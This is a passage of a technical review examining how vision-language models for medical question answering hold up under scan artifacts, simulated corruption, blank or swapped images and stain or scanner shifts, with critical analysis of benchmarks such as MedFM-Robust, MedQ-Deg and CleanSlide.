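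Closed-loop tests under corruption are still rare. Guo and Song cite Bench2Drive-Robust, a 2026 benchmark that covers failures in the camera stream, errors in the car's own position data and delays in its controls. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that adapting five planners during the test raised all their driving scores under heavy noise. That test had only ten routes. Where the method had several versions, the researchers reported the highest-scoring one, which probably exaggerates the benefit.

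## How do scan artifacts affect medical question answering?

Tests of driving models degrade photographs. CT and MRI images are instead calculated from measurements, so errors in a few measurements can leave false patterns across the whole image. These patterns, which radiologists call artifacts, can hide a tumor or look like one.

In the largest medical test, severe corruptions lowered the accuracy of each of 40 VLMs by 3 to 9 points. In another test, one of these models lost 36 points, but unusable replies may account for much of that drop.

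### Where artifacts come from

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from hundreds of angles and counts the photons that come out along each line. If N₀ photons enter, the number that come out is

N = N₀·e^(−p)

where p is the total attenuation along the line. The computer calculates p for every line and then works out which picture would produce those totals.

Beam hardening makes this formula inaccurate. An X-ray tube emits photons of many energies, and tissue absorbs the low-energy ones first, so the beam becomes more penetrating as it travels. The measured p is then too low on long paths, and the middle of the body looks too dark, an effect called cupping. A metal implant stops almost all the photons, so the scanner gets hardly any signal on the lines through the metal, and the calculation spreads the resulting errors across the picture as bright and dark streaks.

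Other scanners have their own artifacts:

| Scanner | Artifact | Cause | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | Ghosting | The patient breathes or moves during a scan that takes minutes | Faint copies of the body, shifted in one direction |
| MRI | Bias field | The radio field is stronger in some places than in others | Brightness that drifts smoothly across the picture |
| Ultrasound | Shadowing | Bone or a gallstone blocks the sound | A dark band behind the object |
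| Ultrasound | Reverberation | Sound bounces back and forth between two surfaces | Evenly spaced false lines |
| X-ray | Scatter | Photons change direction and hit the wrong part of the detector | A haze that lowers contrast |
| X-ray | Exposure error | Too few or too many photons reach the detector | Grain or washed-out areas |

Some artifacts result from deliberate choices. *Perceive and Calibrate* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that hospitals want to reduce radiation and scan faster. Using fewer photons ("low dose") makes a CT image grainy, and measuring from fewer angles ("sparse view") covers it in regular stripes.

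### Simulating a low-dose CT scan

Testers rarely have two scans of the same patient, one with an artifact and one without, so they simulate the artifact. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *MedQ-Deg*, simulate a low dose by adding noise to the measurements instead of the picture. In outline, the method has four steps:

1. Take a clean CT slice and add up the attenuation along many lines at many angles, which gives p for each line.
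2. Choose a low N₀ and calculate the expected photon count, N₀·e^(−p), for each line.
3. Replace each expected count with a random one from a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean.
4. Convert the noisy counts back into attenuation and calculate a new picture from them.

Suppose N₀ is 10,000 photons. A line through soft tissue with p = 2 lets through 1,353 photons on average, with a standard deviation of 37, or about 3% of the count. A line through both hips with p = 7 lets through about nine photons, with a standard deviation of three, or about a third of the count. The error in attenuation is therefore about 12 times as large for the line through the hips, and it appears in the image as streaks running from hip to hip.

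Unlike a streak artifact, Gaussian noise adds an independent random value to each pixel, so it is equally strong everywhere and has no direction. A viewer can average out this noise over neighboring pixels, but not a streak, which is a coherent shape whose position depends on the patient's anatomy. A model that copes with Gaussian noise may therefore still mistake a streak for disease.

Even the better simulation is approximate, because CT images in question-answering datasets are usually ordinary pictures whose gray values have been adjusted for viewing and no longer record the true attenuation.

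### Does equal similarity mean equal damage?

Cui and colleagues set the severity levels in MedFM-Robust by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares small windows of the clean image x and the degraded image y:

SSIM = (2μ_x·μ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂))

Here μ is the average brightness in the window, σ² is the variance, σ_xy is the covariance between the two images, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. The image's score is the average over all windows. Some corruptions can't reach the level-five range at any setting the software tests.

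Matching corruptions by SSIM equalizes how much they change the picture, but does not ensure that they interfere equally with a diagnosis. In a flat gray area, σ_x and σ_xy are zero, so with the usual constant (c₂ = 58.5 for brightness from 0 to 255), random noise with a standard deviation of 10 lowers SSIM to 58.5 / 158.5, or 0.37. A radiologist could still easily see a large tumor through that noise.

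Suppose an artifact erases a lung nodule 10 pixels wide from an image of 512 by 512 pixels. Even if SSIM falls to zero over an area of 20 by 20 pixels around the nodule, the average for the whole image is still about 0.998. By this average, the corruption is too mild to count as level one, but nobody could answer "Is there a nodule?" from the image.

MedQ-Deg bases its severity levels more directly on diagnosis. Three radiologists viewed each corruption over a continuous range of strengths and marked the highest strength that leaves the diagnostic features intact ("mild") and the strength at which a diagnosis is difficult but still possible ("severe").

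### Gemini's 36-point loss

MedFM-Robust, published in May 2026, has 40 corruptions. Twelve are general, and the other 28, such as stain changes on pathology slides, are each specific to one of eight kinds of medical image. Cui and colleagues tested five VLMs on question answering, localization and captioning, with 500 samples for each task. They also tested segmentation networks, which outline organs and lesions.

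Gemini-2.5-flash had the highest clean accuracy, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points under corruption. MedGemma lost only 3.1 points, and the other three models lost fewer than 8.

Gemini's loss looks suspicious next to the results from MedQ-Deg, which takes some of its questions from the same dataset, OmniMedVQA. The table compares the two tests, using severe corruption for MedQ-Deg:

| Model | Clean, SSIM severity | Loss, SSIM severity | Clean, radiologists' severity | Loss, radiologists' severity |
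|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 67.0% | 36.1 points | 67.4% | 5.4 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | about 6 points | 57.3% | 5.8 points |
| MedGemma | – | 3.1 points | 58.5% (4B), 54.9% (27B) | 4.7 points (4B), 5.7 points (27B) |

The two tests give similar results for GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma but differ by 31 points for Gemini. Gemini may have refused to answer questions about poor images, or replied in a format that the scoring program couldn't read, either of which would lower its accuracy. Cui and colleagues don't report how many replies were unusable, but if a third were, that could account for more than half of the loss. Harsher corruption in MedFM-Robust can't easily explain the 31-point difference, because it should have lowered the other models' accuracy too.

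Their figures are also hard to reconcile. They report that motion blur and Gaussian blur, the most harmful corruptions, lowered scores on the questions by around 8 points. But the average losses of Gemini, GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma across all corruptions add up to about 45 points, so the average for the five models would be 9 even if the other two lost nothing. An average over all corruptions can't be larger than the loss from the worst one, so the figures must cover different models or severity levels.

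MedGemma's small drop in accuracy doesn't establish that it is robust, because Cui and colleagues report no blank-image test. Without one, readers can't tell how much of the model's original accuracy came from the images.

### Boxes and captions

MedGemma did much worse at localization, which required it to draw a box around an object. Corruption reduced its accuracy from 65.4% to 22.3%, and that of the newer MedGemma-1.5 from 69.2% to 29.0%. Compression and Gaussian noise did the most harm.

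However, boxes are scored strictly, so a small error in position can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A box counts as correct only if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 50%. A box of exactly the right size fails if it is shifted sideways by more than a third of its width.

Cui and colleagues trained the medical models for localization with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original ones fixed. They conclude that fine-tuning improves performance but reduces robustness. The comparison doesn't support this, because they tested the fine-tuned models on localization and the untuned ones on questions and captions. Localization may be less robust simply because drawing a box requires finer detail than choosing an answer. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini had no such training, but they scored between 0% and 10% on localization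 even with clean images, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning or the task reduced robustness.

Caption scores fell only slightly, by less than 0.02 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how many word sequences a caption shares with a reference caption. Cui and colleagues suggest that captions rely on general image features that survive corruption. Stock phrases may also explain the small drops, because a phrase like "Chest X-ray showing" can raise the score for any chest X-ray, whether or not the model can still detect the abnormality.

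### Forty models under mild and severe corruption

MedQ-Deg has 24,894 questions, 18 types of corruption and seven kinds of image. These are some of the accuracies:

| Model | Clean | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-78B | 74.0% | 72.5% | 68.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 71.4% | 69.9% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5 | 70.3% | 69.1% | 64.3% |
| Hulu-Med-14B (medical) | 70.0% | 70.2% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.6% | 67.3% | 62.2% |
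| Gemma-3-27B | 61.0% | 58.9% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.6% | 58.3% | 52.9% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 45.3% | 45.2% | 42.2% |

Under severe corruption, Gemma-3-27B lost 8.6 points, the most of the 40 models, and Janus-Pro-7B lost 3.1, the least. Medical models had no consistent advantage. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Losses grow faster from mild to severe corruption than from clean to mild. Liu and colleagues call this a "cliff effect", in which models tolerate mild corruption and then collapse, but "collapse" is too strong a word for a loss of 3 to 9 points. The pattern is unsurprising because the radiologists defined mild corruption as leaving the diagnostic features intact and severe corruption as making the diagnosis difficult. People would probably lose more at the severe level too, but MedQ-Deg doesn't include human scores.

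Artifacts such as sparse-view stripes and MRI ghosting lowered scores by an average of 5.4 points, compared with 3.2 for noise, 3.0 for blur and low resolution, and 2.0 for changes in brightness and contrast. These averages support the case against generic noise as a test. The "motion" group had an average loss of 4.6 points, but 91% of its images are simply rotated. The ranking may not hold elsewhere, since blur harmed question answering most in MedFM-Robust. The artifact group also contains only CT, MRI and pathology images, so part of its larger loss may come from the kind of image.

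The scoring rule may also have made some scores too low. The prompt asks for a single letter, and if the reply is longer, the program takes the first capital letter it finds, so "The answer is B" is read as T and marked wrong. This may be why three open models got none of the treatment questions right, which is worse than guessing. The average model answered only about 20% of treatment questions correctly, which left little room for corruption to lower its score. This weakens Liu and colleagues' claim that treatment is the ability most resilient to corruption.

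The radiologists removed questions that could be answered from the text alone, a precaution most of these tests lack. But they identified these questions by reading them, and Kulgod and colleagues' experience with driving questions shows that a model can exploit clues that people miss.

Liu and colleagues also measured confidence by asking each question ten times and checking how consistent the answers were. All 40 models were more consistent than accurate, and the gap grew as the images got worse. Consistency is an imperfect measure of confidence, since a model that always picks option B would count as completely confident. If a model's accuracy falls while its consistency stays the same, the gap grows by the amount that accuracy fell.

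To check its simulations, MedQ-Deg also tested models on 2,000 questions about images with real defects. The models ranked in nearly the same order as they had on simulated defects. This supports using MedQ-Deg to choose between models, but it doesn't show that real defects lower scores as much as simulated ones do.

Accuracy doesn't show how many individual answers changed, and models can be unstable even when the images are undamaged. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026), reversing the order of the slices in brain MRI scans changed GPT-5.4's diagnosis for 5.6% of patients with one type of scan and 14.4% with another.

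### Open-ended answers fall further

Multiple-choice questions give a model a chance to guess, so open-ended ones may reveal more of the damage. Xu and colleagues compared the two on CT images with simulated sparse-view stripes. They scored open-ended answers by ROUGE-1, the overlap in words with a reference answer:

| Model | Closed, clean | Closed, sparse view | Open, clean | Open, sparse view |
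|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 79.6% | 78.2% | 49.2 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% | 65.7% | 34.8 | 29.1 |
| InternVL3-9B | 75.7% | 64.3% | 37.7 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9% | 60.7% | 45.0 | 31.9 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 78.6% | 77.1% | 75.1 | 59.8 |

Lingshu-7B lost 1.4 points on closed questions but 15.3 on open-ended ones. Its training data included SLAKE, the source of Xu and colleagues' questions, so it may have learned which closed answers are likely, and corrupting the images would not affect that knowledge. GPT-5-mini shows the same pattern to a lesser degree. The percentages are consistent with a set of 280 closed questions, so a loss of 1.4 points would be four questions.

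ROUGE-1 doesn't measure medical correctness, and a model also loses points for changing its wording without changing its meaning. Still, the InternVL3 and Qwen models lost more than 10 points on both kinds of question, so the stripes did harm their answers. Typing errors can be just as harmful. Randomly adding, deleting, swapping or replacing letters in the questions lowered InternVL3-9B's score on closed questions by 16.4 points, compared with 11.4 for the stripes.

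### When an artifact raises the score

In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could tell normal from diseased brain MRI scans, chest X-rays and retinal images. The retinal images came from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to show the layers of the retina. The models were GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 11B, MedGemma and BiomedCLIP, a medical model that gives only a probability for each diagnosis. The researchers read and sorted the replies by hand, so their results show how refusals can affect a score.

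The test used 200 images of each kind, half of them normal, and five artifacts: noise, motion, bias field, cropping and rotation. Each artifact had a weak version that left the image readable and a strong version that made it unreadable. The models flagged only 12% to 19% of the unreadable images as poor, depending on the kind of image.

These are the average results with weak artifacts:

| Images | Accuracy, unaltered | Relative change with weak artifacts |
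|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 64.5% | −3.3% |
| Retinal OCT | 60.2% | −9.1% |
| Chest X-ray | 60.4% | −10.5% |

For chest X-rays, a relative loss of 10.5% is about 6 points. The models started only about 10 points above the 50% expected from guessing, so they lost more than half of that advantage. BiomedCLIP fell from 76.0% to 46.6% on X-rays with weak noise.

Some artifacts improved accuracy. Cropping brain scans raised the accuracy of the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 13.3%, to 73.9%, perhaps because it removed the empty background and made the brain larger in the image. A bias field raised GPT-4o's accuracy on brain scans by 8.9%. A suggested explanation is that GPT-4o refused fewer questions about the altered scans, and refusals count as errors, which would mean the artifact didn't help it see the tumor.

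Changing the prompt had an even larger effect. On chest X-rays with motion artifacts, GPT-4o identified 80.9% of the diseased cases when it had to give a one-word answer, but 33.1% when prompted to reason step by step. Cheng and colleagues attribute this kind of decline to more frequent refusals. They acknowledge that their scoring may underestimate GPT-4o and that refusing may be responsible behavior. More frequent refusals could also explain Gemini's loss in MedFM-Robust.

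With 200 images, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 3 points, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. The paper reports very low p-values even for modest changes, but these seem to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same images, which would make them much too low.

MedGemma, which looked the most stable in MedFM-Robust, had poor accuracy here even without artifacts because it called most of the images normal. On chest X-rays, its reasoning contradicted its conclusion in 20.4% of cases without artifacts and 42.7% with weak motion artifacts.

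MedGemma was also the least robust model in a test with real image defects. Cheng and colleagues used photographs of the back of the eye, 100 of high quality and 100 of lower quality that were still readable. MedGemma's accuracy at detecting diabetic eye disease was 41% lower on the poorer photographs. Its specificity, the share of healthy eyes that it called healthy, was 77.5% lower. The two sets show different patients, so poor image quality may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a loss this large is a reason not to rely on MedGemma's 3.1-point loss under simulated corruption as a measure of its robustness.

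### Does training on a few clean images help?

In *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025) tried to make a model more robust. Their benchmark, MediMeta-C, applies seven generic corruptions to five medical datasets at five severity levels. The corruptions are Gaussian and impulse noise, motion and zoom blur, brightness, contrast and pixelation, none of which simulates the physics of a scanner.

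The task is classification, not question answering. The models are versions of CLIP, which turns an image and each possible label into a list of numbers and picks the label whose list is most similar to the image's. RobustMedCLIP is BiomedCLIP with LoRA training on up to 10% of the clean training images from each dataset. This "few-shot" training changes about 1% of the model's parameters, but for blood cells it involves roughly 1,200 images. The table gives accuracy on clean images and the average over all the corruptions for three of the five models:

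| Dataset | Labels | CLIP | BiomedCLIP | RobustMedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 8 | 17.8% / 18.4% | 8.6% / 8.3% | 80.1% / 42.7% |
| Mammograms | 2 | 41.1% / 42.2% | 46.9% / 48.6% | 60.7% / 60.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 3 | 37.5% / 37.0% | 37.5% / 38.0% | 60.9% / 50.8% |
| Back of the eye | 2 | 78.3% / 78.8% | 20.9% / 21.0% | 79.4% / 71.6% |
| Retinal OCT | 4 | 24.3% / 24.9% | 20.7% / 22.1% | 67.7% / 48.2% |

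The models barely degrade under corruption on these five datasets, because most of them were close to guessing on clean images. Imam and colleagues nonetheless conclude that existing models degrade severely. A model that starts with higher accuracy can lose more. On the chest X-rays in MedMNIST-C, an older test with smaller images, corruption reduced MedCLIP's accuracy from 80.1% to 53.4%.

RobustMedCLIP is clearly the most accurate model on corrupted images of blood cells, chest X-rays and the retina. Its accuracy also drops the most between clean and corrupted images of these types, by 37 points on blood cells. The paper's main measure, mean corruption error, doesn't show this drop because it divides the model's error rate on corrupted images by CLIP's and leaves out the model's accuracy on clean images. The training mostly taught the model to do the task, and the model kept part of that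 skill on corrupted images.

RobustMedCLIP's mammogram accuracy probably stayed stable because the model gave nearly the same answer every time. It scored between 59.8% and 61.5% in every condition, close to the 60.43% it would get by always giving one label. UniMed-CLIP, another model in the test, scored exactly 39.57% in every condition, evidently by always giving the other label.

More clean training images didn't reliably add robustness either. When Imam and colleagues increased the share of blood cell images from 7% to 10%, clean accuracy rose from 73.3% to 80.1%, but accuracy on corrupted images fell from 44.8% to 42.7%.

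## Do pathology models use the slide?

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining thin slices of tissue, mounted on glass slides, under a microscope. Many hospitals now scan these slides, and developers have trained VLMs to answer questions about the scans. Researchers have rarely tested these models with badly stained or blurred slides. More often they have removed the slide altogether, and several models trained for pathology then answered the questions almost as well as before.

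### From tissue to tiles

To prepare a slide, a laboratory embeds the tissue in wax, cuts it into slices a few thousandths of a millimeter thick, lays a slice on glass and stains it. The usual stain is hematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Hematoxylin colors cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin colors most of the surrounding material pink. A scanner then produces a whole-slide image, which can contain billions of pixels.

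That is far too many for a VLM to process at once, so software cuts the image into tiles, typically a few hundred pixels wide. Some models answer questions about single tiles. Slide-level models such as SlideChat use an encoder network to turn each tile into a list of numbers, then pass the lists for thousands of tiles to a language model.

Things can go wrong at each step:

| Artifact | Cause | Appearance |
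|---|---|---|
| Stain shift | Laboratories use different dye concentrations and staining times, and scanners record color differently | The same tissue looks paler, darker, pinker or bluer |
| Focus blur | The scanner's autofocus settles at the wrong distance | Nuclei lose their edges and texture |
| Fold | The slice wrinkles as it lands on the glass | A dark band where the tissue is double |
| Bubble | Air gets trapped under the cover glass | A round patch with a hard rim |
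| Pen mark | A pathologist marks an area on the glass | Ink over or around the tissue |

Pen marks are unusual because they can raise a model's score. Pathologists often draw around the tumor, so a model could learn to treat ink as a sign of cancer.

To simulate a stain shift, software uses the law that also describes X-rays passing through the body. For each color channel, the light that gets through a pixel is

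I = I₀·e^(−(a·H + b·E))

where I₀ is the light from the lamp, a and b are the amounts of hematoxylin and eosin, and H and E describe how strongly each dye absorbs that color. The software solves for a and b from the pixel's red, green and blue values, changes them, and calculates a new color. Suppose a nucleus lets through 30% of the red light. Doubling the dye lowers that to 0.30² = 9%, while bare glass still lets through all of it. Simply darkening the picture would dim the glass too, which a stronger stain never does.

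*A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (2026) bases its simulated stains on a library of real ones, so the strength of each change can be measured against real variation. In its tests, more accurate models were not necessarily more stable when the stain changed. The library is still too narrow, because the stains in one collection of clinical slides often fell outside its range.

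### Tests with degraded slides

Apart from the stain changes in MedFM-Robust, there are few direct tests of pathology VLMs under stain, scanner or focus changes. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (January 2026) still described their reliability under real-world shifts as largely unexplored. Most existing tests use CLIP-type models, which pick a label instead of writing an answer.

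One of these models, PathCLIP, failed badly under blur. Zheng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking PathCLIP for Pathology Image Analysis*, tested it on separating tumor from normal tissue in 8,406 lung tiles. Accuracy fell from 92.1% on the original tiles to 52.4% under the mildest of four blurs and 21.8% under the strongest. Normal tiles also make up 21.8% of the set (1,832 tiles), so under the strongest blur PathCLIP was evidently labeling every tile normal and missing every tumor.

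On bone tumors, the strongest blur lowered accuracy only from 69.7% to 59.5%, and blur may not have caused all of that drop. The mildest changes in brightness, contrast, focus and resolution all gave accuracies between 63.1% and 63.7%. Such different changes are unlikely to lower accuracy by about the same amount, so a processing step shared by all the altered images may have lowered the scores.

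*How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (Al Majzoub, Malik and colleagues, 2025) compared tiles from the same slides with and without stain normalization, which adjusts the colors to a standard. The models' performance was 2% to 12% lower without it. The wording of the labels mattered more for some models. CONCH, a CLIP-type pathology model, scored from 39.8% to 66.5% on the same images, depending on which of ten phrasings the researchers used.

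General-purpose VLMs may cope better with differences between slides than pathology encoders do. Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*, showed each model a reference tile and two candidates. One candidate had the same type of tissue but came from another slide, and the other had a different type of tissue but came from the reference's own slide. The model had to pick the one with matching tissue. These are the ranges for five pathology encoders and six general VLMs, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano:

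| Tissue | Pathology encoders | General VLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer | 55–72% | 64–75% |
| Breast cancer, HER2ST dataset | 44–46% | 53–57% |
| Breast cancer, TIGER dataset | 19–23% | 35–46% |

The VLMs beat the encoders overall on all three datasets, but random guessing would score 50%. On TIGER, every model scored below that, picking the tile from the same slide more often than the tile with the same tissue. So did every pathology encoder on HER2ST. Only the colorectal results are good evidence that the VLMs can match tissue despite differences in slide appearance.

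The comparison also favors the VLMs, because they were prompted to ignore staining, while the encoders received no instructions. Two tiles from one slide come from the same patient, so some of their similarity may be biological.

### Scanner tests of pathology encoders

Researchers have tested encoders much more thoroughly. These tests don't measure answers to questions, but they matter for slide-level VLMs, which receive visual information about the tissue only through an encoder.

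*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared ten encoders and found that their robustness varied widely. Its Robustness Index measures whether the tiles an encoder places closest together share a tissue type or only a medical center. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) found that encoders are also sensitive to the choice of scanner.

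Accuracy can hide this sensitivity. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers scanned the same slides on different devices. The models ranked the cases about equally well on each device (measured by AUROC), but their calibration shifted. Suppose a hospital flags every slide with a tumor score above 50%, and a new scanner lowers all scores by 10 points. The ranking stays the same, but a tumor that used to score 55% now scores 45% and goes unflagged.

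*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) found that changing the scanner shifted one encoder's outputs by a nearly constant amount, which may be simple enough to correct. Fine-tuning raised a score for matching the same tissue across scanners from 0.91 to about 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

A specialist network can perform much worse on images from a different scanner. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) trained networks to find dividing cells in breast tumors. The average F1 score was 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner, and 0.325 when networks were trained on images from one scanner and tested on images from another.

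A change of scanner that shifts the encoder's output can change a VLM's answers only if the language model uses that output. Blank-image and image-swap tests check whether it does.

### Blank and swapped pictures

In July 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, tested 18 VLMs with and without images. For eight of them, they also tried blank pictures and wrong pictures, using multiple-choice questions from PathMMU, a pathology benchmark where guessing scores 23.4%. The wrong picture came either from the same part of the benchmark or from a different one:

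| Model | Right picture | No picture | Blank | Wrong, same part | Wrong, other part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patho-R1-7B (pathology) | 63.1% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 44.6% | 43.6% |
| PathGen-LLaVA (pathology) | 62.6% | 51.2% | 51.4% | 57.4% | 56.3% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B (medical) | 57.5% | 45.7% | 41.5% | 42.7% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.6% | 30.5% | 30.4% | 34.5% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.6% | 35.1% | 9.0% | 34.2% | 36.6% |
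| Quilt-LLaVA (pathology) | 42.0% | 35.3% | 35.6% | 34.0% | 34.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.0% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 33.1% | 32.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 36.3% | 32.1% | 30.9% | 33.1% | 33.3% |

All eight models scored highest when given the correct slide image, so they use it. The image helped Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.4 even more, raising Gemini-3-Pro's score from 51.3% to 77.8% and GPT-5.4's from 45.7% to 70.8%. But the text alone accounts for most of every model's score.

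A blank picture can be a poor baseline. PathGen-LLaVA scores 11.2 points higher with the right picture than with a blank one, but even a picture of the wrong tissue adds 5 or 6 points. The model may work better when it receives the kind of input it was trained on. If so, the content of the right picture adds only 5 or 6 points. Qwen2-VL-7B scores 9.0% with blank pictures, far below chance, probably because it refuses to answer or gives unreadable replies.

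Zhang and colleagues argue that training on pathology improves answers more than it improves the use of images. Patho-R1, a model built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scores 11.5 points higher than that model with pictures and 17.3 points higher without them. Adding the picture therefore raises Patho-R1's score by 15.3 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by 21.1. However, a model that already answers more questions correctly without the picture has less room to improve. As a share of the questions each model gets wrong without a picture, the gains are nearly the same, at 29% for Patho-R1 and 30% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

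Removing the guessable questions proved difficult. Zhang and colleagues dropped every question that both GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Pro answered correctly without a picture, filtered the rest with five other models, and had pathologists select 1,500. On these, GPT-5.4 still averaged 49.8% without pictures and Gemini-3-Pro 55.1%. Those scores add up to 104.9%, so both models must have been right on at least 4.9% of the questions, all of which the filter should have removed. Either the models answered differently the second time, or the questions changed after filtering.

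### Blank slides and marked lesions

A pathologist chooses the tissue shown in a tile, but a model given a whole slide has to find the relevant tissue itself. In *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models about cancer spread in 129 lymph node slides. Each model answered the same question with a blank image, the whole slide, and only the lesion an expert had marked. If a model reads tissue, its accuracy should rise from the first condition to the last, but most models gave identical answers in all three.

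The lesion condition is the most informative because it gives the model the tumor itself. With a whole slide, a model may fail because it missed a small tumor, especially if it receives only a sample of the tiles. The condition is informative only for slides with cancer, since a healthy slide has no lesion to mark, and 129 slides are too few to detect small differences.

The same paper, published in September 2026, introduces CleanSlide, a much larger benchmark with 148,654 multiple-choice questions about 9,985 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive. No patient or hospital appears in both the training and test data. Software also rewrote questions that gave away the answer, for instance because the correct option was the longest.

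These are some results on 13,717 test questions that remained after Zhang and colleagues removed the ones that general models could answer without a slide:

| Model | With slide | Blank | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairSlide | 67.4% | 57.8% | 9.6 points |
| SlideChat, retrained on CleanSlide | 62.7% | 56.1% | 6.6 points |
| WSI-LLaVA | 46.6% | 43.4% | 3.2 points |
| SlideChat | 44.7% | 41.0% | 3.7 points |
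| Patho-R1 | 41.7% | 39.8% | 1.9 points |
| LLaVA-Med | 32.9% | 32.9% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.1% | 3.1% | 19.0 points |

Qwen3-VL-8B's gain with the slide is not evidence that it uses the slide. It was one of three models whose wrong answers were used to select the questions, so its score without the slide is low by design. Even a random change to its answers would raise that score. With the slide, it still scores below the 25% expected from guessing.

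PairSlide is the researchers' own model. They trained it on pairs of slides from the same hospital and type of cancer, where the same question has opposite answers, so that guessing from the text can't earn a reward. The paper describes its benefit from the slide as 15.29%, but that number is a composite score:

accuracy with slide × (gain from slide / (1 − accuracy when blank))

For PairSlide this is 0.674 × (0.096 / 0.422), or about 15.3%. The actual gain is 9.6 points.

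Even PairSlide is far from reading slides reliably. When the researchers swapped a slide for one with the opposite finding, the model shifted only about 5% of its probability from one answer to another on average. Of the answer changes whose direction could be judged, 65.5% were in the right direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. No model could score perfectly, because the correct answers come from reports on the whole specimen and each slide shows a single slice of it.

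### When is prior knowledge evidence?

DriveBench treats correct answers given without an image as a flaw in the test. Zhang and colleagues disagree for pathology. They consider a model's knowledge of what is common to be partly legitimate evidence, because pathologists also start with expectations based on the tumor type and revise them after looking at the slide.

By Bayes' rule, two doctors who see the same pattern in the tissue should reach different conclusions if the tumor types differ in how often they invade blood vessels. Suppose the pattern is eight times as common in tumors that have invaded a vessel as in those that haven't. If 20% of tumors of one type invade vessels, the odds of invasion are 1 to 4 before looking at the slide and 8 to 4 after seeing the pattern, a probability of 67%. If only 2% of another type do, the same pattern gives odds of 8 to 49, a probability of 14%.

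This justifies starting from a prior but not relying on it alone. A model that always answers "no invasion" for the first type is right for 80% of patients but wrong for every patient whose treatment might depend on the answer. CleanSlide therefore keeps the guessable questions in its full test but reports a blank score beside the accuracy.

It is also hard to tell whether a model answers from medical knowledge or from clues left in the questions. After the cleaning, Qwen3-32B, a language model that was not given the slides, still answered 41% of the questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to clinical knowledge, but the wording of 8.5% of the questions still hints at the answer. Qwen3-32B also wrote many of the questions, which may make them easier for it to guess. Even a prior learned from TCGA fits the patients in that archive, who may differ from those of a particular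 hospital.

### Where SlideChat learned its answers

In October 2026, much of the same team traced one model's guesses to their origin. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, gave SlideChat 1,227 questions from SlideBench, a benchmark that SlideChat's developers built from TCGA. SlideChat consists of an encoder and a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which the developers tuned on questions and descriptions of slides:

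| Model | Slide | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SlideChat | Shown | 74.82% |
| SlideChat | Removed | 74.41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | None | 43.52% |
| Always the most common letter | None | 40.7% |

The slide was worth 0.41 points, or five questions. Showing the wrong patient's slide made no detectable difference either.

The untuned Qwen2.5-7B barely beat always choosing the same letter, which suggests that the questions are not easy to guess from general medical knowledge. SlideChat without a slide scored 31 points higher on the same questions. It starts from the same language model and differs mainly in its tuning, so the shortcut behind those extra points must come from the tuning data.

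CleanSlide supports the same conclusion. Retraining SlideChat on CleanSlide's questions raised its accuracy by 18 points with the slide and by 15 points with a blank image in its place, even though the test patients and hospitals were new.

Some of what SlideChat learned may be real medical knowledge, such as which grade is most common for a type of tumor. But such knowledge doesn't depend on how the options are lettered, and SlideChat's accuracy fell when Zhang and colleagues moved the options to different letters. When they replaced the correct option with "none of the above", SlideChat scored below the constant-letter baseline. Tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions without slides would be a useful check. If it also reached about 74%, the slides would have contributed almost nothing to the training.

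SlideChat does make some use of the slide, but its developers' benchmark doesn't require it. In CleanSlide's tests on a separate set of breast cancer slides, SlideChat scored 50.9% with the slide and 44.8% without it.

### What can a blur test show?

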